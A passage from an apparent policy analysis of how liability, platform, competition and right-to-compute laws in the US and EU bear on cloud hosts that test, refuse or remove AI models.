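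Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Courts have not settled whether it covers the output of an AI model, which the service itself helps to produce. The same section protects a company that in good faith restricts material it considers objectionable. A host might rely on this second protection if a developer sued, but it might not protect a host that has its own models. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that it does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons.

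In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material that customers store, as long as the host doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. Governments can't require hosts to monitor everything. The Act also usually requires a host to give a statement of reasons when it removes a customer's material or closes an account for breaking the host's terms. It seems likely, though untested, that model weights count as material the customer has stored. If they do, a developer in Europe is already entitled to part of the fair procedure that American developers lack.

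Under both systems, a host's legal position depends partly on what it knows. A host that tests a model, finds it dangerous and keeps selling it is in a worse position than one that never tested it, which gives hosts a reason not to test. The EU rule reduces this problem because a host doesn't lose its protection merely by investigating on its own initiative. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a host not to test models unless it is prepared to act on the results.

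The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, may by contrast give a cloud provider that alters and sells a foreign developer's model more reason to test it first. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. Claims are mainly against the manufacturer, but a company that substantially modifies a product can be treated as its manufacturer, and a seller can be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU.

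#### Competition law

Providers that jointly refuse a model risk an antitrust case, but a provider acting alone has much more freedom. US law generally lets even a monopolist choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a dominant ski company that ended a profitable arrangement with its smaller rival for no good business reason. A cloud provider that dropped a rival's popular model would somewhat resemble that company, so a record of its safety tests would help show that it had a good reason. The developer would also have to prove that the provider had monopoly power, which is difficult when several providers sell the same model.

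EU law is stricter towards dominant companies. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that Google could be abusing its dominant position by keeping another company's app off Android Auto, its system for cars, even though the app could survive without Android Auto. The court reasoned that Google had built the platform for others to use, which is also true of a model catalogue. But it accepted that a company may refuse an app that would endanger the platform's security. A host that refused a model because it endangered the public, rather than the platform, would have to persuade a court that this is an equally good reason.

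#### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed a Right to Compute Act in 2025, and legislators in several other states have proposed similar laws. Montana's act lets the government restrict people's lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This would make it harder for Montana to require hosts to refuse customers, as a state version of SB 1047 might. The act doesn't entitle anyone to a cloud account, so AWS can still turn away a customer there for its own reasons.
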